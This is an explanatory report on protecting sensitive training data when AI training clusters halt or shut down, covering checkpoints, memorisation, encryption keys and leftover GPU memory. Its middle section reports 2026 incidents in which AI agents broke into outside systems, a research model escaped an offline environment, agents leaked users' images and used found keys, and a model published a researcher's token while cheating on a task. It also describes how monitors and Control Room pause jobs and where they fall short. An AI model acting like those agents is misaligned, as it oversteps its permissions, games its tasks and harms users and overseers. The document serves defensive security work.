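# Protecting sensitive training data when an AI cluster is shut down

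## What a training cluster stores and how it is switched off

A training cluster is a large group of servers that work together to train an AI model. During training, the servers repeatedly feed the model a batch of data, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each server, or node, usually holds several accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic.

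Training data can include sensitive material such as medical and financial records, customer messages and internal documents. While a cluster runs, login systems, network rules and the staff who monitor it protect that data. A shutdown weakens some of these protections but leaves most of the data in place. What anyone can recover afterwards depends first on where the copies are.

### The parts of a cluster

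*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the nodes and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone holds datasets and saved models. Users log in through the access zone, which also brings in data from outside. Administrators work in the management zone, where they schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for attacks.

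Each node has a management controller, which matters a good deal for shutdowns. It is a small, separate computer on the motherboard that can restart the machine and change its settings whatever the main operating system is doing. It runs on standby power, so it usually stays reachable after the node has shut down.

The running example is a cluster of 128 nodes, each with eight accelerators and one 30 TB local disk. Each accelerator has 80 GB of its own fast memory. The node and accelerator counts match a reference design in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. The 1,024 accelerators have about 82 TB of memory in total, and the local disks hold about 3.8 petabytes (PB), or 3,800 TB. If each node also has 2 TB of main memory, a common amount in recent clusters, that adds 256 TB. These figures exclude the shared storage systems.

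### The route of one batch

Suppose the training data consists of hospital letters. They start in object storage, a cheap and very large store that keeps each file as a single object with its own identifier. A preprocessing program converts the letters into tokens (word fragments represented as numbers) and writes them to a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that all the nodes can read at once. There are now two copies of the letters, and tokenizing does not protect the second, because anyone with the same tokenizer, which is often public, can turn the numbers back into text.

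Operators also spread data over different kinds of drive, and whoever retires such a system has to find them all. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of training the Apertus models, describes how the engineers stored checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) on large hard disks and kept the solid-state drives for data that programs read in many small pieces.

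Nodes may copy the letters from the file system to their own disks. DDN, a storage vendor, sells software that uses these disks as a cache, so that a node doesn't have to fetch the same data over the network twice. In the running example, a dataset smaller than 30 TB could in principle end up in full on each of the 128 disks.

The next copy is in main memory. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports measurements from a cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs, for which the company supplied the management software. At the start of a session, each node took about 25 minutes to load about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into its page cache, the part of main memory where the operating system keeps recently read files. Traffic from storage then fell to almost nothing because the nodes were reading from memory. The 60 nodes that trained together held about 12 TB in their page caches.

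The page cache belongs to the operating system, so ending the training program does not empty it. In some of Lablup's restarts, programs read more data than the node fetched from storage, a sign that they were reusing the cache of an earlier session. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the AI company Zyphra used this deliberately when training a model. Each node had 2 TB of main memory, and the team let the page cache grow to 1 TB of it. They wrote that the cache "persists after program termination". It held several recent checkpoints and recent training samples, which made restarts nearly instant. Neither team tested whether an outsider could read the leftover data. File permissions still apply to cached files, but an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can bypass them.

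The node then copies the batch into accelerator memory, which also holds the weights and the gradients (the corrections that training computes for each weight). The text takes up very little of this memory. In the main phase of the training that Lablup observed, each GPU processed 28 sequences of about 4,000 tokens at a time. Those token numbers take up less than a megabyte but represent roughly 85,000 English words, about the length of a novel. At the same setting, the running example would hold about 88 million words in accelerator memory at any moment.

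On Lablup's cluster, the software copied each checkpoint from GPU memory to a buffer in main memory and then to shared storage. It set the buffer aside at the start of training and reused it for every save, so the last piece written presumably stays there until something overwrites it. Lablup counted 523 saves in 55 days, mostly a little over two hours apart. Storage use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB in that time, mainly because of checkpoints. A team that shuts down a cluster like this has hundreds of old models to account for as well as the current one.

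A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the optimizer state, the running totals that training needs in order to resume. By Anthony and colleagues' formula, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the working weight and another 8 or 12 bytes for the optimizer state. A checkpoint of their 8.3-billion-parameter model is therefore between 83 and 116 GB, of which the weights make up about 17 GB. Large runs split the state across accelerators. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) explains that each GPU may hold either a full replica or a unique fragment, so a thief with one disk might get only a fragment. At Zyphra, however, one process wrote the complete weights and the others wrote only their shares of the optimizer state, so the first process's output was enough to run the model.

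Most training logs record numbers such as error rates and temperatures, but a program that fails on a malformed letter may well print the letter in the log. Guo and Tomlinson also note that operators often have to log users' requests and the model's answers, which do contain text.

### Halt, power-off and retirement

A halt stops the software while the machines stay powered on. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September 2026 were halts, but most halts are more ordinary. For example, Lablup recorded 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, an average of one every 56 hours.

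In a power-off, someone cuts the electricity, by plan or in an emergency, and intends to restart the machines later. Retirement permanently removes machines, or a rented service, from an organisation's use. As far as the data on its disks is concerned, a node can be retired even in the middle of a training run. When a GPU failed at Zyphra, the team's software picked a new node, restarted the run and sent the old node back to IBM for repair.

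The disk inside a server rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, keeps its data through a reboot. When the customer stops, hibernates or terminates the server, AWS cryptographically erases every block on that disk, according to its *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*. Termination also wipes main memory, according to AWS's *How instance termination works*. Storage volumes that the customer attached over the network can remain after the server is terminated.

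| Copy | After a halt | After a power-off | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in object storage | Stays | Stays | Stays until someone deletes it |
| Tokenised data on the file system | Stays | Stays | Stays until sanitization |
| Cache on an owned local disk | Stays | Stays | Stays until sanitization |
| Cache on a rented AWS local disk | Stays | Gone once the customer stops the machine | Gone |
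| Main memory | Stays until reused | Fades | Gone |
| Accelerator memory | May stay until cleared or overwritten | Fades | Gone |
| Checkpoints | Stay | Stay | Stay, as do any copies elsewhere |
| Logs | Stay | Stay | Often stay, on a separate system |

Sanitization here means making the data on a storage medium infeasible to recover for a given level of effort. Deleting a file usually doesn't achieve this, because it removes the file's index entry but leaves the contents on the disk for a while.

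### Why a checkpoint counts as sensitive data

A checkpoint does not normally include the training text, but it can still reveal some of it. Models can memorise particular passages during training, encoding them in the weights precisely enough to reproduce them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they took a 100-token passage at every position, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. The probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given all the tokens before it, so a model that assigned a 90% probability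 to every correct token would produce the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50).

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the wider book collection, but the amount varied enormously between books. Passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book and 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. Cooper and colleagues then gave the model the opening characters of the Harry Potter book, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output, with a few lines of code to move it on to each new chapter. It regenerated nearly the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

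Good guessing by the model does not explain the result. The researchers ran the same test on books published after the model's training data ended. In one of these books, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations scored at least a trillion times below the threshold.

Popular books are a poor stand-in for hospital letters, however, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested a closer case in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, with each item appearing between one and 50 times. Then they gave the model the text before each item and checked whether it supplied the item itself. With Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate was 16% for items that appeared five times,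 64% for ten times and 95% for 20 times. A further test on Gemma 2 2B used the same 50 items at every repetition count, and the rate rose from zero for one appearance to 90% for ten.

Real records often repeat information. A patient's phone number may appear on every letter in the file, and a model is much more likely to reproduce it than a remark a doctor made once. Noor and colleagues tested only small models of one to two billion parameters, and their attacker could only send prompts. Someone who has stolen a checkpoint can try as many prompts as they like and read the probabilities directly, so these rates probably understate how much that person could extract.

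Differentially private training, a known countermeasure, limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted items in 9,600 attempts against models trained this way. However, some models became much less accurate. Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where random guessing would score about 33%. Developers who need a capable model may not accept such a loss.

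Claims of extraction also need care when the text is short, because a model can sometimes guess it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token snippets of Wikipedia it had never seen about 24% as often as snippets from its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore predictable text. Guesswork could also produce phone numbers and email addresses, but the zero rate for items that appeared once in the Gemma test suggests that it contributed little there. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also found that some passages leave a clear statistical trace in the weights even though no realistic number of prompts would produce them, so a failed attempt at extraction does not prove that a checkpoint contains no memorized text.

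I would not conclude from this that every checkpoint is equivalent to its dataset.

A checkpoint holds a small, unpredictable part of the training data, and material that the data repeats is more likely to be included. Nobody can easily determine which part it holds, so it makes sense to guard the checkpoint as closely as the data.

### Encryption and its keys

Encryption at rest means that a system scrambles data before writing it to disk and unscrambles it only for a program that has the key. The key that scrambles the data is called the data key, and a cluster has many of them, often one per disk. Operators protect each data key by encrypting it with another key, the wrapping key, and store the encrypted data key next to the data. Whoever controls the wrapping key therefore controls access to the data.

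A key management service stores the wrapping keys and controls who may use them. It often relies on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without revealing them.

When a node in the running example starts up, it sends its encrypted data key to the key management service. The service checks the node's identity, decrypts the data key and sends it back. The node keeps the key in main memory and can then read its 30 TB disk. With XTS-AES-256, a common disk cipher, each data key is 64 bytes, so access to all 3.8 PB depends on about 8 KB of keys.

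How well disk encryption protects the data depends on the kind of shutdown. After a halt, the data key is still in memory and the disk is still readable. Blocking the wrapping key then prevents future unlocking but doesn't remove keys the nodes already have. After a power-off, the memory contents fade, and the disk stays unreadable until the key service releases the key again. In cryptographic erase, the owner destroys every copy of the keys so that the data can never be recovered.

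On AWS servers with local disks, a hardware module generates a separate encryption key for each customer and volume, and destroys the key when the customer stops the machine. Customers cannot turn this off or supply their own key. Destroying the key keeps the data from the next customer, but also from an investigator who wants to examine the disk. AWS's *data protection* guide describes a similar arrangement for main memory on some processors, where the host destroys the memory keys when it reboots or loses power.

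### Five adversaries

Whether a leftover copy matters depends on who might come looking for it.

The next or neighbouring tenant is another customer of the same provider, who may have no particular target and look through whatever data a rented machine still contains. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody properly clears accelerator memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the data left in it. A neighbour who shares the hardware at the same time may also try to break out of a container or virtual machine, the software that isolates customers from each other. This adversary does not exist on a cluster with a single owner and user.

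Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who already have access. Some may want to sell data, take it to a new job or do damage, and some expose it by accident. They can reach whatever their accounts allow, which for an administrator may include the datasets, every checkpoint and the management tools. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. Switching off the nodes does little to stop an insider whose account can still access the object storage.

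A remote intruder, whether a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, wants data or weights to sell, exploit or hold to ransom. Intruders usually get in with stolen credentials or through flaws in internet-facing systems. They can also get in through management controllers, where Guo and Tomlinson cite known weaknesses that leak credentials, allow full remote access or let an attacker move on to the server itself. In a power-off, the intruder loses access to the nodes but may keep access to the storage and the controllers.

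Another adversary is someone who obtains the hardware, such as a thief, a repair firm, a recycler or the buyer of a second-hand server. They usually have no password, but they have the disks and plenty of time. Memory is useful to them only if they get to it very quickly. Encryption at rest works best against this adversary, provided the keys did not leave with the disks.

The provider owns or runs the machines, so it can reach the hardware, the software beneath the customer's own and, in many arrangements, the keys. Even if it has no wish to look at a customer's data, a court can compel it to, a rogue employee can act in its name, and its equipment passes to others if it goes bankrupt. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and operators, each of whom needs protection from the others. One answer they discuss is confidential computing, in which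 the processor handles data inside a protected area that even the operator cannot read.

### What existing standards miss

Few of the many security standards for data centres fit AI training clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, compared widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the international ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of sites that train the most advanced models. It found that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, which did not include AI training. They do not define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. They also give too little guidance on who may read or alter a checkpoint, which the foundation calls a "portable copy of the model". A company could therefore plausibly pass an audit even if it protected its stored checkpoints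 less well than its payroll data.

The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system and giving the management network the strictest level of protection. Its analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, so it leaves out the risk from neighbouring tenants and most of the risk from the provider. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers both, but none of its fourteen threat headings concerns shutdown or disposal, and its advice on faults is mostly about keeping a job running.

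That emphasis reflects what operators care about. The foundation points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. In the running example, every hour of a halt wastes 1,024 accelerator-hours, and operators face pressure to restart well before anyone has checked what the halt left exposed.

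## OpenAI's training halts of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped training some of its most advanced models twice between July and October 2026. Both times it halted jobs because of what its models had done on the internet, and no published account mentions cutting the power. The accounts explain fairly well how the company stopped its models, but they contain much less about the data those models were using.

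### The August pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running code and using other software.) According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company selectively paused inference, which means running a model to produce output, for frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume.

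OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) puts its start in late July. The largest planned run and many other workloads that OpenAI had not yet moved to more secure systems were still on hold on August 18. Some of these may have been idle for four weeks by then, because OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20.

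The clusters were therefore never completely idle. Some jobs resumed while others waited, so the storage, networks and login systems they shared presumably had to stay up. Unless OpenAI separately restricted access, anyone whose account could open a paused job's dataset before the halt could still open it.

OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", the permissions an account holds all the time, whether or not its owner needs them. Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that the company had narrowed certain access permissions. Neither description specifies whether the cuts applied to staff, the accounts that jobs run under, or both.

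OpenAI also set a rule for future emergencies. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages the safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### The September stop

On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, so the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

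Detection took about a tenth of the total time. Nearly all of the delay came after a person had seen the alert, and TechSpot did not report what happened between then and the manual stop, or why the automatic stop failed. If the August rule applied to this alert, the manual stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and made the pause public on September 25. TechSpot reported that the pause also covered running these models with tools, while Kahn quoted Micah Carroll of OpenAI as writing that "all inference" for them had stopped. OpenAI said it would not restart until it had confirmed its fix and testers had attacked the system again. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI announced in late October that training and internal use had resumed,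 with no internet access during frontier training.

OpenAI did not resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. An abandoned run usually leaves checkpoints that no later run needs, but investigators may want them, and they may contain memorised training text. Someone therefore has to decide how long to keep them and who may open them.

### The 35-second halt

By November OpenAI had a central system, Control Room, for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's description of it, also titled *Control Room*, a model's output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

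凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room pauses a training job. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they either raise an alert or automatically pause the job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission to run, and refuses the request if it does not. The pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine caches recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engine refuses every request until the service is back.

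The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours are not directly comparable because they are measured from different moments. The 35 seconds begin with a halt order. In September the automatic order either never came or had no effect, and most of the two and a half hours passed before a person stepped in. The direct link from the monitors to Control Room may therefore matter more than the speed of the halt. Refusing requests by default also addresses only one kind of failure. If a monitor misses a problem or fails to send the order, Control Room is still working normally and the job continues.

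Another limit matters more for data. The check takes place when a job requests model output, which reinforcement learning and evaluation do constantly. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of stored text, does not depend on these requests, so refusing them would not by itself stop a pretraining job. Pretraining jobs usually read the most data, and an operator would have to end them through the cluster's scheduler.

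### What stays open after the output stops

Suppose the operator of the 128-node cluster in the running example is using reinforcement learning to train a model on hospital letters, and orders a halt. The model stops producing text within 35 seconds, but other programs in the job may still be running, including a script the model started a minute earlier to copy files.

At 10 gigabits per second, a modest speed for a data centre, a script could send out about 44 GB in 35 seconds, more than twice the size of the weights of Zyphra's 8.3-billion-parameter model. In two and a half hours it could send about 11 TB. A halt fast enough to interrupt an agent's plan may therefore be too slow to prevent a leak. These figures are not an estimate of what the model in the September incident could have sent, because it had only limited access.

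Even after every program in the job has ended, the letters may remain in main memory and accelerator memory. The shared file system is still mounted, so each node can open its files. The local disks are still readable because the nodes hold their data keys. The job probably also used an access token, which works like a password, to fetch letters from object storage. That token remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it, and anyone who copied it may be able to use it from another machine.

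Control Room works quickly because a job must request permission repeatedly. A node usually requests its disk's key only at startup, so blocking the wrapping key may take weeks to have an effect. Object storage works more like Control Room because it checks the token each time a program requests a file. If the system allows tokens to be revoked early, an operator can cut off access to the stored files almost as fast as the model's output, but this requires a separate order.

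An operator can't close every route to the data at once, because investigators need some of them. After the July attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs". All the local disks in the running example, by comparison, hold 3.8 petabytes. Agent logs can include the material the agents read, so they may be as sensitive as the training data itself. OpenAI expected its review to take "months", according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Some people need to read the logs throughout that time, even if everyone else has lost access. Deciding the order in which to close the routes is part of designing the shutdown.

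### Leaked images and a published token

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting websites. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* that the agents had apparently obtained the images from OpenAI's stored training data. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure.

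This leak came from running jobs, and nobody has connected it with a shutdown. It is still useful evidence about access, because AI agents can act as insiders, and these could apparently read stored user data and send it outside the company. Halting them would have prevented further posts, but it would not have removed the 53 images from other companies' servers, and it might not have stopped the next job with the same permissions from reaching the dataset.

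OpenAI had anonymised the images. Its process strips out names, contact details and metadata (information attached to a file, such as where a photo was taken), but three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it may miss some identifying information. A face, for example, can identify someone without a name attached. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. The harm could range from trivial to serious.

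The leak did not expose enterprise customers' data, because OpenAI does not use it for training. OpenAI does train on consumers' data unless they opt out. Keeping data out of the training store protects it whatever happens to the cluster later, and no halt procedure protects it as reliably.

According to the same day's disclosures, an internal model had published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. TechSpot reported that in other incidents OpenAI's agents found developer keys online and used them to access data from the US Census Bureau. Other agents, as well as human thieves, can therefore find and use a published token, and stopping the model that published it does not invalidate it. TechSpot did not report what the researcher's token gave access to or how soon anyone revoked it.

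### What the accounts leave out

OpenAI's August account does not mention encryption keys. It also leaves out whether the company disconnected storage from the paused workloads, cleared the nodes' memory or replaced the credentials the jobs had used. Kahn's and TechSpot's reports on the September pause omit the same details.

OpenAI also does not say who could open the datasets and checkpoints of a paused run, or whether researchers whose work had stopped kept their usual permissions. The most relevant measure it describes is the reduction in standing privileges, which it presents as a lasting improvement to its research environment.

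OpenAI's silence on these points is only weak evidence that it neglected them. A company has good reasons not to publish details of its key management, and OpenAI wrote its announcements to address public concern about models acting on their own. But without those details, outsiders cannot use the two pauses as an example of how to protect data. The pauses are good evidence of how long a halt takes and how a developer can restart its work in stages.

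### Anthropic's delayed run

On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the delay did not follow a security incident. Amodei wrote that pretraining would move from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

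A training run that has not started has no batches in memory and no half-trained checkpoints. Anthropic can also set up access and keys before the weights exist. OpenAI had to tighten security around workloads already running, which it said came at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

For a company that planned to start training in November, the main concern is the dataset. The company has probably collected most of its data by then, and may have tokenised it too. Those copies now stay in storage for at least six more weeks, available to the people and programs that prepared them. In the meantime, some people may ask for their records to be deleted. Before training, the company can still do this by removing the record and rebuilding the tokenised copy. Once a run is under way, deleting the record from storage does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

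Companies also reassign people and machines during a delay. Other teams may borrow the idle accelerators, but this should not give them access to the dataset for the delayed training run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Those researchers may no longer need the data from their old jobs, but since they still work at the company, nobody has an obvious reason to close their accounts.

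## What stays in memory after a job ends or the power is cut

OpenAI's accounts of its two pauses do not mention whether anyone cleared the nodes' memory afterwards. This step is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that a program's data disappears when the program ends. That assumption is safe for most purposes in a server's main memory, where old data may stay in a freed page for a while, but the operating system fills the page with zeros before another program can read it. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, pointed out that GPUs offered no such guarantee. A program could request GPU memory, write nothing to it, and read what an earlier program had left there.

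When a GPU doesn't clear its memory between jobs, the main reason is speed. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw graphics quickly, and clearing memory uses bandwidth, which often limits how fast a GPU program runs. An accelerator also can't detect a change of user, because it receives the same kinds of command whether the next job belongs to the same researcher or to a stranger.

Most of an accelerator's data sits in global memory, the 80 GB per accelerator in the running example. Each accelerator also has registers and a few megabytes of fast local memory inside the chip, where programs keep the numbers they are currently working on. Clearing one of these memories does not clear the others.

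### What the early experiments recovered

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) showed that a program can recover data that an earlier program left in GPU memory. The first program wrote a known series of numbers to global memory, made a second copy there, and exited. Another program requested memory, ran the same code without supplying any data, and read back the copy. It recovered everything if it requested exactly as much memory as the first program had released, and only part otherwise.

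Zhou and colleagues showed that this worked on real software. From an ordinary user account, they recovered pieces of web pages left by Google Chrome, fragments of text from PDFs opened in Adobe Reader, and images from GIMP and Matlab. The GPU did not store the width of each image, so they had to work it out from the similarity between neighbouring rows. A batch of tokenised hospital letters would need much less reconstruction, but a thief would have to find the batch, which is less than a megabyte, among 80 GB of other numbers.

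*Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments most relevant to a shutdown. The researchers wrote recognisable strings to the global memory of NVIDIA cards, performed an action that might clear it, and then searched for the strings. The result depended on error correction, a setting that reserves part of the memory for check bits, which let the card detect and repair flipped bits.

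| Event between writing and searching | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user | Leak | Leak only if the driver stayed loaded |
| Soft reboot (restart without cutting the power) | Leak | No leak |
| GPU reset | Leak | No leak |
| New virtual machine on the same GPU | Leak | No leak |
| Hard reboot (power off, then on) | No leak | No leak |

The data stayed in memory until the power was cut, unless error correction was on. In that case the driver (the software through which the operating system controls the GPU) cleared the memory each time it loaded. Maurice and colleagues concluded that the clearing was a side effect of error correction, because error correction needs the memory to start in a known state and the same driver cleared nothing when error correction was off.

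*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes other experiments, by Bellekens and colleagues, in which a GPU reset did not remove the data and only a hard reboot did. The two results are compatible if those cards lacked error correction or had it turned off.

Scrubbing that happens only as a side effect of starting the GPU driver is weak protection, because an operator can lose it by changing a setting for some other reason. The driver normally unloads when no program is using the GPU and reloads for the next one. Operators who want to avoid the delay can turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded. NVIDIA's *Driver Persistence* confirms that the driver still scrubs memory for error correction when it initialises a GPU, which takes about one to three seconds, and that it skips this step if the GPU is already initialised.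 *Node Health Checks*, from the AI cluster rental company Crusoe, lists persistence mode among the checks run on idle nodes every five minutes, presumably to make sure it is on. On a cluster that keeps persistence mode on, the scrubbing that protected users in Maurice's tests would not happen between jobs.

The cards in these experiments are more than a decade old, and drivers have changed a lot since, so the leaks may not occur on current accelerators. But administrators of a large computing centre still treated leftover data as a problem in 2024, and researchers had by then found a new leak in the chips' local memory.

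### LeftoverLocals

In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers with two small programs, a writer and a listener. The writer fills local memory with a marker value, such as 123, and finishes. The listener then reads local memory without writing to it first and checks for the marker. If the listener finds it, the GPU has failed to separate the two programs, which could belong to different users or run in different containers.

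The leak appeared on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google found it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected, and two tests on an Intel machine found no leak. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA may have fixed the problem because earlier researchers had focused on its cards.

To show the consequences, the researchers eavesdropped on another user's conversation with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Their graphics card, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one reading captured about 5.5 MB. The model had about 33 layers, and readings across all of them added up to 181 MB per query. About 80 MB of this was fragments of the model's weights, enough for an attacker to identify a publicly available model and download the rest. The attacker then needed only the 4 KB of numbers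 that entered the model's last layer to calculate each word of the answer. The reconstructed text missed or repeated some words but was easy to follow.

This attack threatens a running service more than a halted cluster. The listener has to run on the GPU between the victim's calculations, because each new calculation overwrites what the last one left in local memory. After a job stops, local memory contains only data from its final calculations, while global memory may still hold the whole batch and all the weights. A listener also can't run during a job on an accelerator that runs only one job at a time.

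In discussing fixes, Sorensen and Khlaaf describe an open-source driver for AMD cards that already wiped local memory after each calculation. The wipe was a separate task, so a listening program could be queued between the calculation and the wipe. More generally, clearing memory protects the data only if nobody else can use the accelerator until the clearing is finished.

### What AMD and NVIDIA clear now

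AMD still considered its devices affected when Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote their paper in February 2024. AMD has since added a mode, described in its *GPU Memory Leaks*, that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the registers between them. On Linux, according to the kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the driver makes jobs take turns and runs a cleaning program between them that wipes local memory and registers. An administrator can also start the cleaning program by hand, for instance when a user logs out.

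AMD leaves this mode off by default. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, an AMD bulletin about a related flaw, warns that the mode will slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. AMD began releasing the fixes in May 2024, but for the MI210, one of its data-centre accelerators, the version that separates virtual machines needs a firmware update dated June 2025. Even a fully updated cluster may lack the protection, because someone also has to switch it on.

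None of this clears global memory, where most of the data is. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* describes a separate flaw that let a malicious program read data that another program had left in global memory. Linux drivers have included a fix since kernel 6.10, and AMD does not believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for AI and scientific computing. This is reassuring for training clusters that use AMD accelerators, such as Zyphra's, but it relies on AMD's own assessment.

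On NVIDIA accelerators, memory scrubbing for error correction still happens at initialisation, so an operator who wants to be certain that memory is cleared between jobs has to trigger the clearing deliberately.

### A clearing script after every job

Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) write in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that data from the previous user's job remains in GPU memory and registers unless it is cleared. The supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research laboratory, therefore puts the manufacturer's clearing steps into an epilog, a script that the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to nodes) runs after each job.

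The centre also gives each node to one user at a time and sets the permissions on each GPU so that only the user the scheduler assigned it to can open it. These rules close the gap that Sorensen and Khlaaf found in the AMD driver, because no other user's job can start on the node until the epilog finishes.

Using the manufacturer's steps is safer than writing a program to overwrite the memory. Maurice and colleagues tried a program that allocated as much GPU memory as it could and filled it with zeros. Because the memory had become fragmented, the program missed some of it, and they later recovered some of the old data. They recommended resetting the GPU with error correction on, or reloading the driver.

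Clearing the accelerators takes little time. If a reset takes about as long as NVIDIA's figure for initialisation, clearing eight accelerators one after another would take at most 24 seconds. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* advises keeping these scripts as short as possible, and a reset of this length fits that advice. SchedMD develops the widely used scheduler Slurm.

### When the script does not run

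The epilog normally runs even when a job is killed. In Slurm, a background program on each node, separate from the job, starts the epilog when the job terminates. If the epilog fails, the leftover data stays where it is, but Slurm takes the node out of service so that no new job can start there.

AI-HPC-MU's *Zeta A100 SXM4 80GB*, a guide for users of the Zeta server, describes an example from March 2026. Someone cancelled a language model that was running on all eight of the server's GPUs, but some of the model's processes did not shut down properly and held on to their GPU memory. The epilog detected this, Slurm marked the server as unavailable, and the next job had to wait for an administrator.

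The epilog there, however, detected memory that a program was still holding. Data left in memory that a program has released is harder to notice, because monitoring tools count that memory as free. Crusoe checks for residual GPU memory before each job and resets GPUs that still have some afterwards. The Ohio Supercomputer Center added a health check after new jobs ran out of memory because old ones had not released it, a problem described in *GPU Memory Not Released Causing OOM in Subsequent Jobs*. These checks keep jobs from failing, but a GPU could pass them with all the data from the last batch still in memory. An operator who wants to protect that data should therefore reset the GPU after every job, even if the checks find no residual memory.

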